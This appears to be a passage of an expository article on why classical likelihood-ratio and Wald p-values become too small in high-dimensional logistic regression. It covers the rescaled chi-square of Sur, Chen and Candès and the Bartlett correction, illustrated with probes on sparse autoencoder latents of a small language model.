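# Likelihood-ratio p-values when many model internals are tested at once in high dimensions

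## What does a likelihood-ratio p-value promise, and what is being tested inside a model?

A likelihood-ratio test compares two fits of a statistical model to the same data, one with a given feature and one without it. Including a feature never makes the fit worse, and even a useless feature can improve it by chance. The p-value is the probability that a useless feature would improve the fit at least as much as the tested feature did. Software computes this probability using a theorem that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1938 for models with few features and many examples. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often have thousands of features and only a few thousand labelled examples.

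Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to find which features inside a language model are related to sentiment, a typical problem of this kind. The model was Pythia-70M, which is small at 70 million parameters, and the data were 4,096 film-review sentences from SST-2, each labelled positive or negative. A second network extracted 32,768 features from one layer of Pythia. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active features and chose among them with knockoffs, a method that doesn't use p-values. An analyst could also run a logistic regression on the same data and read the p-values off the output.

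### Latents, probes and attributions

An activation is the number that a unit inside a neural network outputs for a given input. At each token (a word or a piece of a word) a layer outputs a whole vector of activations, *h*. Single activations are hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites *h* as a longer vector *z* with mostly zero entries and then rebuilds *h* from it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives the standard form:

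$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of *z* is a latent. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus, in the version that Enkhbayar describes, a penalty on the sum of the latents' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The latents that result often match a single recognisable concept, according to *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts.

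A sentence has many tokens but only one label, so the analyst also needs a rule for reducing a latent's values to one number per sentence. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses either the mean over at most 64 tokens or the value at the final token. Either way, the result is a table with 4,096 rows and 32,768 columns, plus a column of labels.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations or latents. An attribution is an estimate of how much a latent changes the network's own output. One way to estimate this is ablation, which means setting the latent to zero, rerunning the rest of the network and recording the difference. The two can disagree when a latent tracks sentiment closely but no later layer uses it. A probe will then pick it up, but an ablation will show no effect. Regression p-values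 concern only the relation between latent and label. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association with sentiment does not establish that the 129 latents selected by the knockoffs matter causally.

### Logistic regression and its two tests

Logistic regression is one of the generalised linear models (GLMs). Penn State's *Binary Logistic Regression*, a set of course notes, divides a GLM into a probability distribution for the outcome, a weighted sum of the features, and a link function that connects the mean of the outcome to that sum. Write $x_i$ for the features of example *i*, $\beta$ for the weights and $\theta_i = x_i^\top\beta$ for the weighted sum, which statisticians call the linear predictor. With the usual ("canonical") link, the outcome has the density that Fan, Demirkaya and Lv (2017), in *Nonuniformity of P-values Can Occur Early in Diverging Dimensions*, take as their starting point.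 Its logarithm is

$$\log f(y_i) = \tfrac{1}{\phi}\left[\theta_i y_i - b(\theta_i)\right] + \text{a term free of } \theta_i.$$

The function *b* determines the model, and its derivative $b'(\theta_i)$ is the mean of $y_i$. Choosing $b(\theta)=\theta^2/2$ gives linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance φ. Choosing $b(\theta)=\log(1+e^\theta)$ with φ = 1 gives logistic regression, in which $y_i$ is 0 or 1 and the probability of a 1 is $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}/(1+e^{\theta_i})$.

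The log-likelihood is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the labels actually observed:

$$\ell(\beta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i x_i^\top\beta - \log\left(1+e^{x_i^\top\beta}\right)\right].$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE), $\hat\beta$, is the set of weights that maximizes the log-likelihood. Setting the derivative to zero gives $X^\top(y-\hat\pi)=0$, where *X* is the table of features and $\hat\pi$ is the vector of fitted probabilities. No formula solves this equation in general, so software solves it iteratively. If some hyperplane perfectly separates the positive sentences from the negative ones, the equation has no finite solution, because increasing the weights always improves the fit.

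Now suppose the analyst wants to test $H_j: \beta_j = 0$, the hypothesis that latent *j* has no weight in the model. The likelihood-ratio test (LRT) needs a fit with all the features and another, $\hat\beta_{(-j)}$, without the *j*th:

$$2\Lambda_j = 2\left[\ell(\hat\beta) - \ell(\hat\beta_{(-j)})\right].$$

The Wald test needs only the full fit. It divides the estimated weight by its estimated standard error:

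$$z_j = \frac{\hat\beta_j}{\mathrm{SE}_j}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_j^2 = \left[(X^\top \hat W X)^{-1}\right]_{jj}, \qquad \hat W = \mathrm{diag}\{\hat\pi_i(1-\hat\pi_i)\}.$$

The matrix $X^\top\hat W X$ is the estimated Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. The sharper the peak, the smaller the weight's standard error. Under the usual theory, if $H_j$ is true, both $2\Lambda_j$ and $z_j^2$ follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. The p-value is the share of this distribution above the observed statistic, so a statistic above 3.84 gives a p-value below 0.05.

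### One test by hand

The calculation is short for a latent that is either on or off. *Logistic regression*, a chapter of online lecture notes, has a two-by-two table of treatment against success that can serve as an example if "treatment" stands for "latent on" and "success" for "positive sentence". The latent is then on in 21 sentences, 9 of them positive, and off in 24, 7 of them positive.

Without the latent, the best fit gives every sentence the same probability of being positive, 16/45. The log-likelihood is

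$$16\log\tfrac{16}{45} + 29\log\tfrac{29}{45} = -29.287.$$

With the latent, the best fit uses 9/21 for the sentences where it is on and 7/24 for the others:

$$9\log\tfrac{9}{21} + 12\log\tfrac{12}{21} + 7\log\tfrac{7}{24} + 17\log\tfrac{17}{24} = -28.828.$$

Twice the difference is 0.92, and about 34% of the chi-square distribution lies above that. For the Wald test, the estimated weight is the log of the odds ratio, $\log\frac{9/12}{7/17} = 0.600$, and its standard error is $\sqrt{1/9+1/12+1/7+1/17} = 0.629$. Their ratio is 0.95, which squares to 0.91 and again gives a p-value of about 0.34. With only 45 sentences, we can't distinguish the difference between 43% and 29% positive from chance.

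Penn State's notes include a larger table of 5,375 students, in which 20.3% of those with a smoking parent smoke, compared with 13.9% of the rest. The LRT statistic is 29.12 and the Wald statistic is 27.34, both far above the 3.84 cutoff. The notes treat this kind of agreement as evidence that the large-sample approximation is working, and recommend the LRT when the tests differ. That recommendation is sound for a table like this, but both tests rely on the same large-sample theory, so their agreement can't rule out an error that comes from that theory.

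The LRT is preferred because the Wald standard error can grow faster than the estimate when fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so that stronger evidence yields a smaller Wald statistic (the Hauck–Donner effect). *Logistic regression* illustrates this with 25 trials and a null probability of one half. Its formula gives a Wald statistic of 3.31 for 23 successes but only 3.11 for 24. If the latent above were on in all 21 positive sentences and off in all 24 negative ones, the Wald statistic would not exist, while the LRT statistic would be 62.2.

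### Why a chi-square appears

*The Large-Sample Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio for Testing Composite Hypotheses* (Wilks, 1938) shows that the null distribution of 2Λ does not depend on the details of the model. If the null hypothesis is true and removes *k* free parameters, then 2Λ converges to a chi-square with *k* degrees of freedom as the number of examples, n, goes to infinity. Removing one latent from a regression means k = 1.

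Stanford's *The generalized likelihood ratio test* (2016) has a short derivation for a model with a single parameter θ whose true value is $\theta_0$. Expand the log-likelihood around its peak $\hat\theta$:

$$\ell(\theta_0) \approx \ell(\hat\theta) + (\theta_0-\hat\theta)\,\ell'(\hat\theta) + \tfrac12(\theta_0-\hat\theta)^2\,\ell''(\hat\theta).$$

The slope at a peak is zero, so the middle term vanishes. The curvature $\ell''(\hat\theta)$ is close to $-nI(\theta_0)$, where $I$ is the Fisher information in one example. Rearranging,

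$$2\Lambda = 2[\ell(\hat\theta)-\ell(\theta_0)] \approx \left[\sqrt{nI(\theta_0)}\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)\right]^2.$$

For large n, the quantity in brackets is approximately standard normal, so its square is approximately chi-square. The chi-square distribution is exact at every sample size when the data are Gaussian with unknown mean and known variance 1, because the log-likelihood is then exactly a parabola. If the null mean is zero, for example, 2Λ equals $n\bar X^2$.

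Elsewhere, the derivation needs a log-likelihood that is close to a parabola over the range where the estimate is likely to fall, and an estimate that is close to normal around the truth, with the spread that the Fisher information predicts. Several formal conditions ensure both. The examples must be independent draws from the model, and the true parameter must lie in the interior of the parameter space. MIT's *Wilks's Theorem; A Likelihood Ratio Test for Nested Composite Hypotheses* (2015) adds that the null hypothesis must be a smooth subset of the full model and that the Fisher information matrix must be strictly positive definite, so that no parameter is redundant. Latents can easily break that last condition. If one is zero on all 4,096 sentences or is an exact copy of another, the MLE has no unique value. The MLE must also exist. Finally, p, the number of features in the regression,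 must stay fixed while n grows. Analysts tend to forget this condition because it does not appear in the software's output.

### When a p-value is valid

A p-value is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any level *u* with probability at most *u*:

$$\Pr(P \le u) \le u \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

This is the definition in the 2024 book *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, which calls a p-value "exact" if it meets the bound with equality. An exact p-value is uniform under the null, so 5% of its values fall below 0.05 and 0.1% fall below 0.001. Other valid p-values fall below some thresholds less often than this, but never more often.

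A p-value computed from discrete data can be valid without being exact. In an example from *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (2010), the null hypothesis is that X is uniform on the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and large values of X are evidence against it. The p-value is (11 − X)/10. Under the null hypothesis, it is at or below 0.1 with probability 0.1, but the probability that it is at or below 0.15 is also 0.1, because its next possible value is 0.2.

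The bound must hold under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. $H_j$ sets only $\beta_j$ to zero and leaves the other weights free. A p-value that behaves well when no latent at all relates to sentiment (the global null), and badly when some other latents do, is therefore not a valid p-value for $H_j$. And the chi-square p-value from logistic regression carries no guarantee at any particular n and p. Wilks' theorem covers only the limit.

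A valid p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 1% probability that the latent is unrelated to sentiment. Validity for each latent also does not keep false discoveries rare over a whole search. If none of the 32,768 latents had any relation to the label and every p-value were exact, about 1,640 would still fall below 0.05, so large searches require far smaller p-values.

### Which hypothesis: joint and marginal tests

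Here m is the number of hypotheses tested, and p is the number of features that share one regression. The two are easy to confuse but can differ enormously. The ratio κ = p/n is the number of features per observation in the regression, and it does not depend on m.

| Analysis of the 4,096 sentences | p | m | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every latent in a regression of its own | 1 | 32,768 | 0.0002 |
| A probe on 20 latents, all weights tested | 20 | 20 | 0.005 |
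| The 512 most active latents together, all weights tested | 512 | 512 | 0.125 |
| The same regression, one latent of interest | 512 | 1 | 0.125 |
| All latents together | 32,768 | 32,768 | 8 |

The analysis in the last row is impossible with ordinary maximum likelihood because there are eight times as many weights as sentences. The top row is a set of marginal tests, each on a regression with one feature. The rows between are joint tests, each on the weight of one feature in a regression that includes all p features. Fan and colleagues point out that a marginal regression uses the whole sample for a single feature, so the classical theory applies, but that correlations among features often make the joint question the interesting one.

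The marginal and joint tests have different null hypotheses about the same latent. The marginal null is that sentences with high and low values of the latent are equally likely to be positive. The joint null is that the latent adds no information about whether a sentence is positive once the other p − 1 features are in the model.

Suppose two latents both respond to words of praise, and one is slightly less noisy than the other. Each predicts sentiment on its own, so both marginal nulls are false. But the noisier latent may add no information to the other, in which case its joint null is true. A latent can also have a true marginal null and a false joint null. Suppose latent A rises with both praise and sentence length, while latent B measures only length, which is unrelated to sentiment in these data. B's marginal null is then true. But in a regression with A, B gets a negative weight because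 subtracting length from A leaves a better measure of praise, so B's joint null is false.

Whether the marginal or the joint hypothesis is appropriate depends on the research question. The marginal hypothesis suits a researcher who wants to use a single latent as a sentiment detector. A researcher who wants to know whether a latent carries information that the others lack needs the joint hypothesis, and the answer depends on which other latents are included. An analyst who keeps the 512 most active latents and discards the other 32,256 therefore changes the hypothesis in every joint test.

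### The Gaussian linear model as a benchmark

A large p does not by itself spoil a joint test. In linear regression with independent Gaussian noise of constant variance, the estimated weight is exactly normal around the true one, whatever the sample size. Dividing it by an estimated standard error gives

$$t_j = \frac{\hat\beta_j}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{[(X^\top X)^{-1}]_{jj}}}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n-p},$$

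where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and p counts every fitted weight. Under $H_j$ this ratio follows Student's t distribution with n − p degrees of freedom exactly, for any p below n, provided that no feature is a linear combination of the others. With 4,096 examples the test is as valid with 4,000 features as with four. It does lose power as p approaches n, and recent work tries to win some of that back: Sengupta and Janson (2024), in *The ℓ-test*, construct a more powerful test for cases where most true weights are zero, with the same finite-sample guarantee as the t-test.

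What protects the linear model is the exact distribution of *t*, and not Wilks' theorem. The lecture notes *Linear models* write the LRT statistic in terms of residual sums of squares, and for a single weight their formula reduces to

$$2\Lambda_j = n\log\left(1+\frac{t_j^2}{n-p}\right) \approx \frac{t_j^2}{1-\kappa}.$$

When p is much smaller than n, the right-hand side is close to $t_j^2$ and the chi-square is a good approximation. With 512 features and 4,096 examples, the right-hand side is too large by a factor of 8/7, and an analyst who compared it with the chi-square cutoff of 3.84 would reject about 6.7% of true null hypotheses instead of 5%. With 2,048 features, the analyst would reject about 17%. In linear regression, an analyst can avoid this error by using the t distribution, which accounts for the p fitted weights.

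The protection depends on the Gaussian noise. Fan and colleagues recall that with other noise the least-squares estimate is still approximately normal if p grows more slowly than n, but generally not if p is a fixed fraction of n. A sentiment label is 0 or 1, so its noise is not Gaussian, and its variance, $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$, changes with the weights the analyst is estimating. Logistic regression has no general counterpart of the t distribution. The standard p-values for the 512 latents would come from the chi-square approximation at κ = 1/8. In *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur, Chen and Candès (2017) proved for Gaussian features under the global null that this approximation gives p-values that are too small whenever p is a fixed fraction of n.

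## What happens to the test when the features are a fixed fraction of the examples?

Wilks' theorem applies when the number of latents being tested stays fixed and small as the number of sentences grows. Sur and colleagues studied the case where the number of latents, p, grows in proportion to the number of sentences, n. With κ = p/n fixed at 1/8, there are 512 latents for 4,096 sentences, 1,024 for 8,192, and so on. The chi-square approximation never becomes accurate in this case, however large the dataset, because its error depends on κ, which doesn't change.

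### The theorem

The theorem makes three assumptions. Each example's features are an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, in which no feature is a linear combination of the others. The global null holds, so every label is a fair coin flip (the regression has no intercept). And p/n tends to a number κ between 0 and 1/2 as both grow. Then, for every feature *j*,

$$2\Lambda_j \;\xrightarrow{d}\; a(\kappa)\,\chi^2_1,$$

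which means that the distribution of the statistic approaches that of a chi-square variable multiplied by a(κ). An analyst who drops *k* features at once gets $a(\kappa)\chi^2_k$, for any fixed *k*. The rescaling factor a(κ) depends on nothing except κ. It exceeds 1 as soon as κ is positive and is about 1.5 at κ = 0.3. To repair the p-value, the analyst divides 2Λ by a(κ) and looks up the result in the usual chi-square table.

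Correlations among the Gaussian features don't change the null distribution of 2Λ. The likelihood depends on the features only through their weighted sum, so the analyst could replace correlated features with uncorrelated combinations of them and get the same fit. The hypothesis that one original weight is zero then becomes a linear equation in the new weights. A rotation turns that equation back into "one weight is zero", and rotating independent standard Gaussian features doesn't change their distribution. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) uses the same idea to extend later results, for data with signal, to correlated features.

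### Why the theorem stops at κ = 1/2

With enough features, some hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly even when the labels are coin flips, and the MLE is then infinite. Chen, Sur and Candès, in *Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression Is Asymptotically a Rescaled Chi-Square*, a set of slides, credit the threshold to the information theorist Thomas Cover, who worked it out in the 1960s by counting the ways in which hyperplanes can divide a set of points. For n points in general position with random labels, his count gives

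$$\Pr(\text{separable}) = 2^{-(n-1)}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

This is the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than p heads. The expected number of heads is about n/2, so the probability rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as p passes n/2. With 4,096 sentences, it is 2% at 1,984 features, 50% at 2,048 and 98% at 2,112.

Sur and colleagues reach the same threshold through geometry. They flip the sign of all the features in every negative example, which leaves the distribution of the features unchanged because Gaussian features are symmetric. Separation then means that some weight vector gives all n examples a positive score. The score vectors that the weights can produce form a random p-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space, so the data are separable exactly when this subspace enters the orthant in which every coordinate is positive.

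A theorem from convex geometry uses a cone's "statistical dimension", which is the expected squared length of a standard Gaussian vector after projection onto the cone. A randomly oriented subspace almost certainly meets the cone away from the origin if their dimensions add up to more than n, and almost certainly meets it only at the origin if they add up to less. Here the subspace has dimension p. Projecting onto the orthant sets the negative coordinates to zero, which halves the expected squared length from n to n/2, so the orthant has statistical dimension n/2. The subspace therefore almost certainly meets the orthant away from the origin when p exceeds n/2.

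Beyond the threshold, the fits with and without the tested feature both classify every example correctly, so both log-likelihoods approach zero, as does 2Λ. Separation occurs at a smaller ratio of features to examples when some features predict the label.

### The two equations behind a(κ)

The value of a(κ) comes from two equations in two unknowns, τ and b, and has no simple formula. The equations are based mainly on the function $\rho(t) = \log(1+e^t)$.

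Take the linear predictor of an example and choose its sign so that a positive value favours the wrong label. Call this the example's wrong-way score, *u*. The example then subtracts ρ(u) from the log-likelihood, and the derivative ρ′(u) is the probability that the fit assigns to the wrong label. The proximal operator of ρ is

$$\mathrm{prox}_{b\rho}(z) = \arg\min_{x}\left\{b\,\rho(x) + \tfrac12(x-z)^2\right\}.$$

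It starts from a value *z* and returns a compromise between staying near *z* and reducing ρ, with *b* setting how much ρ counts. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the result *x* satisfies $x = z - b\rho'(x)$. The distance moved is therefore

$$\Psi(z;b) = z - \mathrm{prox}_{b\rho}(z) = b\,\rho'\!\left(\mathrm{prox}_{b\rho}(z)\right).$$

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, sketch where this operator comes from. Let *z* be example *i*'s wrong-way score when the regression is fitted without that example. Refitting with the example included lowers its score to approximately $\mathrm{prox}_{b\rho}(z)$, because the new fit uses its label. So Ψ measures how far including an example moves its own prediction toward its label.

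With Z a standard normal variable, and Ψ′ the derivative of Ψ in its first argument, the equations are

$$\tau^2 = \frac1\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\Psi(\tau Z;b)^2\right], \qquad \kappa = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\Psi'(\tau Z;b)\right], \qquad a(\kappa)=\frac{\tau^2}{b}.$$

If the features have variance 1, τ is the standard deviation of the score that the fitted model gives to a fresh example. The first equation makes this spread consistent with the pulls of the n examples used in the fit. In the second, Ψ′ equals $b\rho''/(1+b\rho'')$, with ρ″ evaluated at the refitted score. Ψ′ is the share of any change in the outside prediction that the example's own label cancels. In linear regression, statisticians call this quantity leverage. The leverages of the n examples add up to p, the number of fitted weights, so their average is p/n, as the second equation states.

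Sur and colleagues prove that the equations have a unique solution for every κ below 1/2. At κ = 1/8, the numerical solution is b ≈ 0.656, τ² ≈ 0.753 and a ≈ 1.147. Since τ is about 0.87, a probe fitted to 512 useless Gaussian features would give about a third of new sentences a probability above 70% or below 30%, when the right answer is 50% for all of them. Analysts who want a(κ) for their own data can use the function `lrt_glm` from the R package glmhd. According to the notes in its source file, *adjust anova*, the function compares 2Λ with a rescaled chi-square and gets the constants from a companion function, `find_param`.

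### How the proof works

The proof first derives the size of the estimate $\hat\beta$ and then relates 2Λ to one of its coordinates. By the symmetries above, we can treat the features as independent and the labels as all equal.

The standard tools require a minimum amount of curvature everywhere, but the logistic log-likelihood flattens out far from the origin. Sur and colleagues extend the cone argument to show that $\|\hat\beta\|$ stays bounded when κ < 1/2. Within a bounded region the curvature has a positive lower limit, which is enough for the standard tools to work.

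They then find the length of $\hat\beta$ with approximate message passing. This is an iterative algorithm that alternates between multiplying by the feature table (or its transpose) and applying a simple function to each entry, with a correction term that keeps the entries approximately Gaussian from round to round. A single number, $\tau_t$, describes the state of the algorithm at round *t*:

$$\tau_{t+1}^2 = \frac1\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\Psi(\tau_t Z;b_t)^2\right],$$

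where $b_t$ solves the second equation for the current $\tau_t$. The τ in the theorem is the value at which this recursion stands still. Nobody needs to run the algorithm on data. Its use is that its iterates converge to the MLE while their length is known at every round, so $\|\hat\beta\|^2$ must converge to τ². No direction is special when the features are independent Gaussians and no feature matters, so $\hat\beta$ points in a uniformly random direction. Each coordinate of such a vector is approximately normal, and hence $\sqrt{p}\,\hat\beta_j$ converges to a normal variable with mean 0 and variance τ².

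The last step leaves one feature out. Let $\hat u_i$ be example *i*'s score in the full fit and $\tilde u_i$ its score in the fit without feature *j*. Expanding around the full fit gives

$$2\Lambda_j = \sum_{i=1}^n \rho''(\hat u_i)(\tilde u_i-\hat u_i)^2 + \tfrac13\sum_{i=1}^n \rho'''(\cdot)\,(\tilde u_i-\hat u_i)^3 .$$

The linear term vanishes, as it does in the derivation of Wilks' theorem. Dropping a useless feature changes each score by roughly $n^{-1/2}$. The n cubes therefore add up to something of order $n^{-1/2}$, which vanishes, while the n squares add up to something that doesn't. The authors show that the sum of squares comes to

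$$2\Lambda_j \approx \frac{p}{b}\,\hat\beta_j^2 .$$

Since $p\hat\beta_j^2$ behaves like τ² times a chi-square, 2Λ behaves like τ²/b times a chi-square, which is the theorem.

The log-likelihood, with the other weights refitted, is still close to quadratic in $\beta_j$, as in the textbook derivation of Wilks' theorem. But its curvature, p/b, implies a variance of b/p for the estimate, while the actual variance is τ²/p. The classical argument assumes these two variances are equal.

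### Why useless features inflate the statistic

The mismatch is easier to see from the point of view of one new feature, added after the other p − 1. Let $r_i$ be the residuals of the fit without it, that is, each label minus its fitted probability. The feature's correlation with them gives its score statistic, $S_j=\sum_i x_{ij}r_i$. Sur and Candès show heuristically that the new weight is approximately $S_j/C_j$, where $C_j$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood in $\beta_j$ once the other weights can adjust. It follows that

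$$2\Lambda_j \approx C_j\hat\beta_j^2 \approx \frac{S_j^2}{C_j}.$$

With no other features in the model, every fitted probability is 1/2 and every residual is ±1/2. For a feature with variance 1, $S_j^2$ averages n/4. The curvature is also n/4, so the ratio averages 1, which is the mean of a chi-square with one degree of freedom.

Now suppose the model already contains 511 other useless features. They have fitted some of the noise in the labels, so the mean squared residual is 0.218 instead of 0.25. This alone would make the statistic too small, but the curvature per example falls further, to 0.190. One reason is that the other features can match part of the new one by chance, and only the remaining part contributes to the curvature. The other is that the model is overconfident, with fitted probabilities spread away from 1/2. An example with fitted probability π contributes to the curvature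 in proportion to π(1 − π), which is largest at 1/2. The statistic is therefore inflated by a factor of 0.218/0.190, or 1.147.

Gaussian linear regression with a known noise variance makes a good comparison. The residuals shrink there too, and the other features imitate the new one in the same way, but each effect amounts to a factor of 1 − κ and they cancel. The curvature doesn't depend on the fitted values, so overconfidence does no damage. This is why Chen and colleagues give the linear model a rescaling factor of exactly 1. (The factor 1/(1 − κ) in the linear-regression benchmark arises only when the analyst has to estimate the noise variance.)

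### The factor when κ is small

An expansion shows how much each effect contributes. Near zero, $\rho'(x)\approx\frac12+\frac x4$ and $\rho''(x)\approx\frac14-\frac{x^2}{16}$. To leading order, b and τ² both equal 4κ. The refitted score $x=\mathrm{prox}_{b\rho}(\tau Z)$ is approximately τZ − b/2, so its mean is about −2κ and its mean square is about 4κ.

The average of ρ″(x) is then $\frac14(1-\kappa)$. Expanding the leverage as $b\rho''-(b\rho'')^2$ turns the second equation into

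$$\kappa \approx \frac b4(1-\kappa)-\frac{b^2}{16}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b\approx 4\kappa(1+2\kappa).$$

For the first equation, the average of ρ′(x)² is

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac14(-2\kappa)+\tfrac1{16}(4\kappa)=\tfrac14(1-\kappa),$$

and therefore

$$\tau^2 = \frac{b^2}{\kappa}\cdot\tfrac14(1-\kappa)\approx 4\kappa(1+4\kappa)(1-\kappa)\approx 4\kappa(1+3\kappa).$$

Dividing τ² by b gives

$$a(\kappa)\approx\frac{1+3\kappa}{1+2\kappa}\approx 1+\kappa .$$

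To first order, the statistic is too large by a fraction κ, the number of features per example. For a probe on 20 latents with 4,096 sentences, κ is 0.005, and a test at a nominal level of 5% would reject about 5.06% of true null hypotheses, an excess too small to notice. With 512 latents, the exact factor of 1.147 raises the rejection rate to 6.7%. The first-order rule is close there, giving 1.125, but at κ = 0.3 it gives 1.3 when the true factor is about 1.5. As κ approaches 1/2, the factor climbs so steeply that Sur and colleagues plot it on a logarithmic axis running up to 25.

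As κ tends to 0, a(κ) tends to 1. The LRT therefore remains correct under the global null whenever p/n tends to 0, even though a classical normal approximation for the individual weights fails once p grows faster than $n^{2/3}$.

### The Wald test has the same error

Comparing the LRT with the Wald test doesn't reveal the problem, because under the global null the two statistics converge to each other.

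Write $G = X^\top\hat WX/n$ for the average curvature matrix. The squared standard errors $\mathrm{SE}_j^2$ then average $\frac1p\cdot\frac1n\mathrm{Tr}(G^{-1})$. As part of their proof, Sur and colleagues show that $\frac1n\mathrm{Tr}(G^{-1})$ converges to b, and that with independent features of variance 1 the individual squared standard errors settle near the same value. So $\mathrm{SE}_j^2\approx b/p$, and

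$$z_j^2=\frac{\hat\beta_j^2}{\mathrm{SE}_j^2}\approx\frac pb\,\hat\beta_j^2\approx 2\Lambda_j .$$

The squared Wald statistic has the same limit as the likelihood-ratio statistic, a(κ) times a chi-square. Correlation between features doesn't change this, because it scales the estimate's true spread and its reported standard error by the same factor. With 512 latents, the two tests would agree closely on almost every latent, and both would reject too often.

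The reported standard error of $\hat\beta_j$ is too small, but by less than the textbook theory might suggest. The Fisher information at the true weights predicts a variance of 4/n. The software evaluates the information at the overconfident estimate, where the log-likelihood is flatter, so it reports a variance of about (1 + 2κ) times 4/n. The actual variance is about (1 + 3κ) times 4/n. At κ = 1/8 the exact multiples are 1.31 and 1.50. Plugging in the estimate therefore happens to account for more than half of the extra variance, and a Wald test that used the true Fisher information would do much worse.

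Sur and Candès attribute the distorted statistic to the larger variance of the estimate and the wider spread of the curvature matrix's eigenvalues. The wider spread raises b, which is in the denominator of a(κ), so it offsets part of the inflation that the larger variance causes.

### The simulation

Sur and colleagues checked the theorem on 400 synthetic datasets, each with n = 4,000 examples, p = 1,200 independent Gaussian features (κ = p/n = 0.3) and coin-flip labels. Every feature is null, so the experiment yields 480,000 p-values that should be uniform.

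| Share of p-values at or below | Classical | Bartlett-corrected | Rescaled by a(κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 3.64% | 1.70% | 0.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.752% | 0.231% | 0.101% |
| 0.01% | 0.158% | 0.034% | 0.010% |

The classical p-values fall below 5% about twice as often as they should, and below 0.01% about sixteen times as often. Multiplying a chi-square by 1.5 predicts shares of 11.0% and 0.15% at these two cutoffs, close to the simulation's results. This modest factor has such a large effect at the smaller cutoff because the tail of a chi-square falls off very fast, so stretching it greatly increases the small probability beyond a distant cutoff.

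The paper describes the classical p-values as LRT p-values, but the R command it gives for extracting them returns Wald p-values. This should make very little difference to the first column, because the two statistics have the same limit.

The rescaled p-values also pass a formal test for uniformity. With the p-values sorted into 20 equal bins, the chi-square statistic was 16.0 on 19 degrees of freedom, compared with 5,599 for the Bartlett-corrected p-values. The theorem describes a limit, but the rescaled p-values were also close to uniform with only 200 examples and 60 features. A rerun with features equal to ±1 gave similar results.

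### Why the Bartlett correction falls short

Statisticians have long known that the chi-square approximation is imperfect in small samples, and the Bartlett correction is their standard remedy. A chi-square variable with one degree of freedom has mean 1. The LRT statistic has a slightly different mean, which for fixed p takes the form

$$\mathbb{E}[2\Lambda_j] = 1+\frac{\alpha}{n}+O\!\left(\frac1{n^2}\right).$$

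The correction estimates α and divides 2Λ by 1 + α/n, so that the mean is right up to terms of order 1/n².

For logistic regression under the global null, Sur and colleagues quote the estimate

$$\alpha_n=\frac n2\left[\mathrm{Tr}(D_p^2)-\mathrm{Tr}(D_{p-1}^2)\right],$$

where the diagonal matrix $D_p$ holds the leverages of the n examples in a linear regression on all p features, and $D_{p-1}$ holds those without feature *j*. It isn't hard to see what this comes to when p is large. With Gaussian features every leverage is close to p/n, so the squared leverages add up to about p²/n. Without feature *j* they add up to about (p − 1)²/n. The difference is close to 2p/n, which makes $\alpha_n$ approximately p. The Bartlett correction therefore divides the statistic by

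$$1+\frac{\alpha_n}{n}\approx 1+\kappa .$$

This is exactly the first-order expansion of a(κ), so the correction omits the higher-order terms. For fixed p the omission is harmless, because those terms shrink like 1/n². When p grows with n, each further power of 1/n comes with a matching power of p, so the omitted terms become multiples of κ², κ³ and so on, which don't shrink with more data at the same κ.

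In the simulation, the correction divides the statistic by 1.3 when it should divide by about 1.5. The corrected statistic is therefore too large by a factor of 1.15. Under the chi-square distribution, this should put 6.8% of p-values below 5%, close to the 7.0% in the table. At κ = 1/8 the same correction would be much closer to the right one. It would divide by 1.125 when it should divide by 1.147, and about 5.2% of p-values would fall below 5%.

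## How fast can the number of features grow before classical p-values fail?

When κ stays fixed at 1/8, the chi-square p-values stay too small however many sentences the analyst collects. Most of the older theory concerns a milder case, in which p grows more slowly than n, so κ shrinks to zero. The classical p-values then become exact in the limit if p grows slowly enough, and the bounds on its growth are powers of n. With 4,096 sentences, $n^{1/2}$ is 64 features and $n^{2/3}$ is 256.

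These rates describe a sequence of ever larger datasets, so they don't give a cutoff for any single one. For example, a theorem that needs p²/n to tend to 0 doesn't guarantee accurate p-values for 50 latents and 4,096 sentences, and it doesn't imply that they fail for 70 latents.

### The early rates

For least squares with non-Gaussian noise, the condition that p/n must tend to 0 goes back to Peter Huber in 1973. Least squares is a favourable case because the estimate is a linear function of the outcomes.

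In 1988, Stephen Portnoy studied maximum likelihood for independent draws from a single distribution in an exponential family, without regression. GLMs are built on these families. According to Fan and colleagues, he proved that the MLE is asymptotically normal if $p^2/n$ tends to 0. He also studied the LRT of a simple hypothesis, which specifies the value of every parameter. Sur and colleagues cite his condition that $p^{3/2}/n$ must tend to 0 for the chi-square approximation to this test, which allows $p$ to grow almost as fast as $n^{2/3}$.

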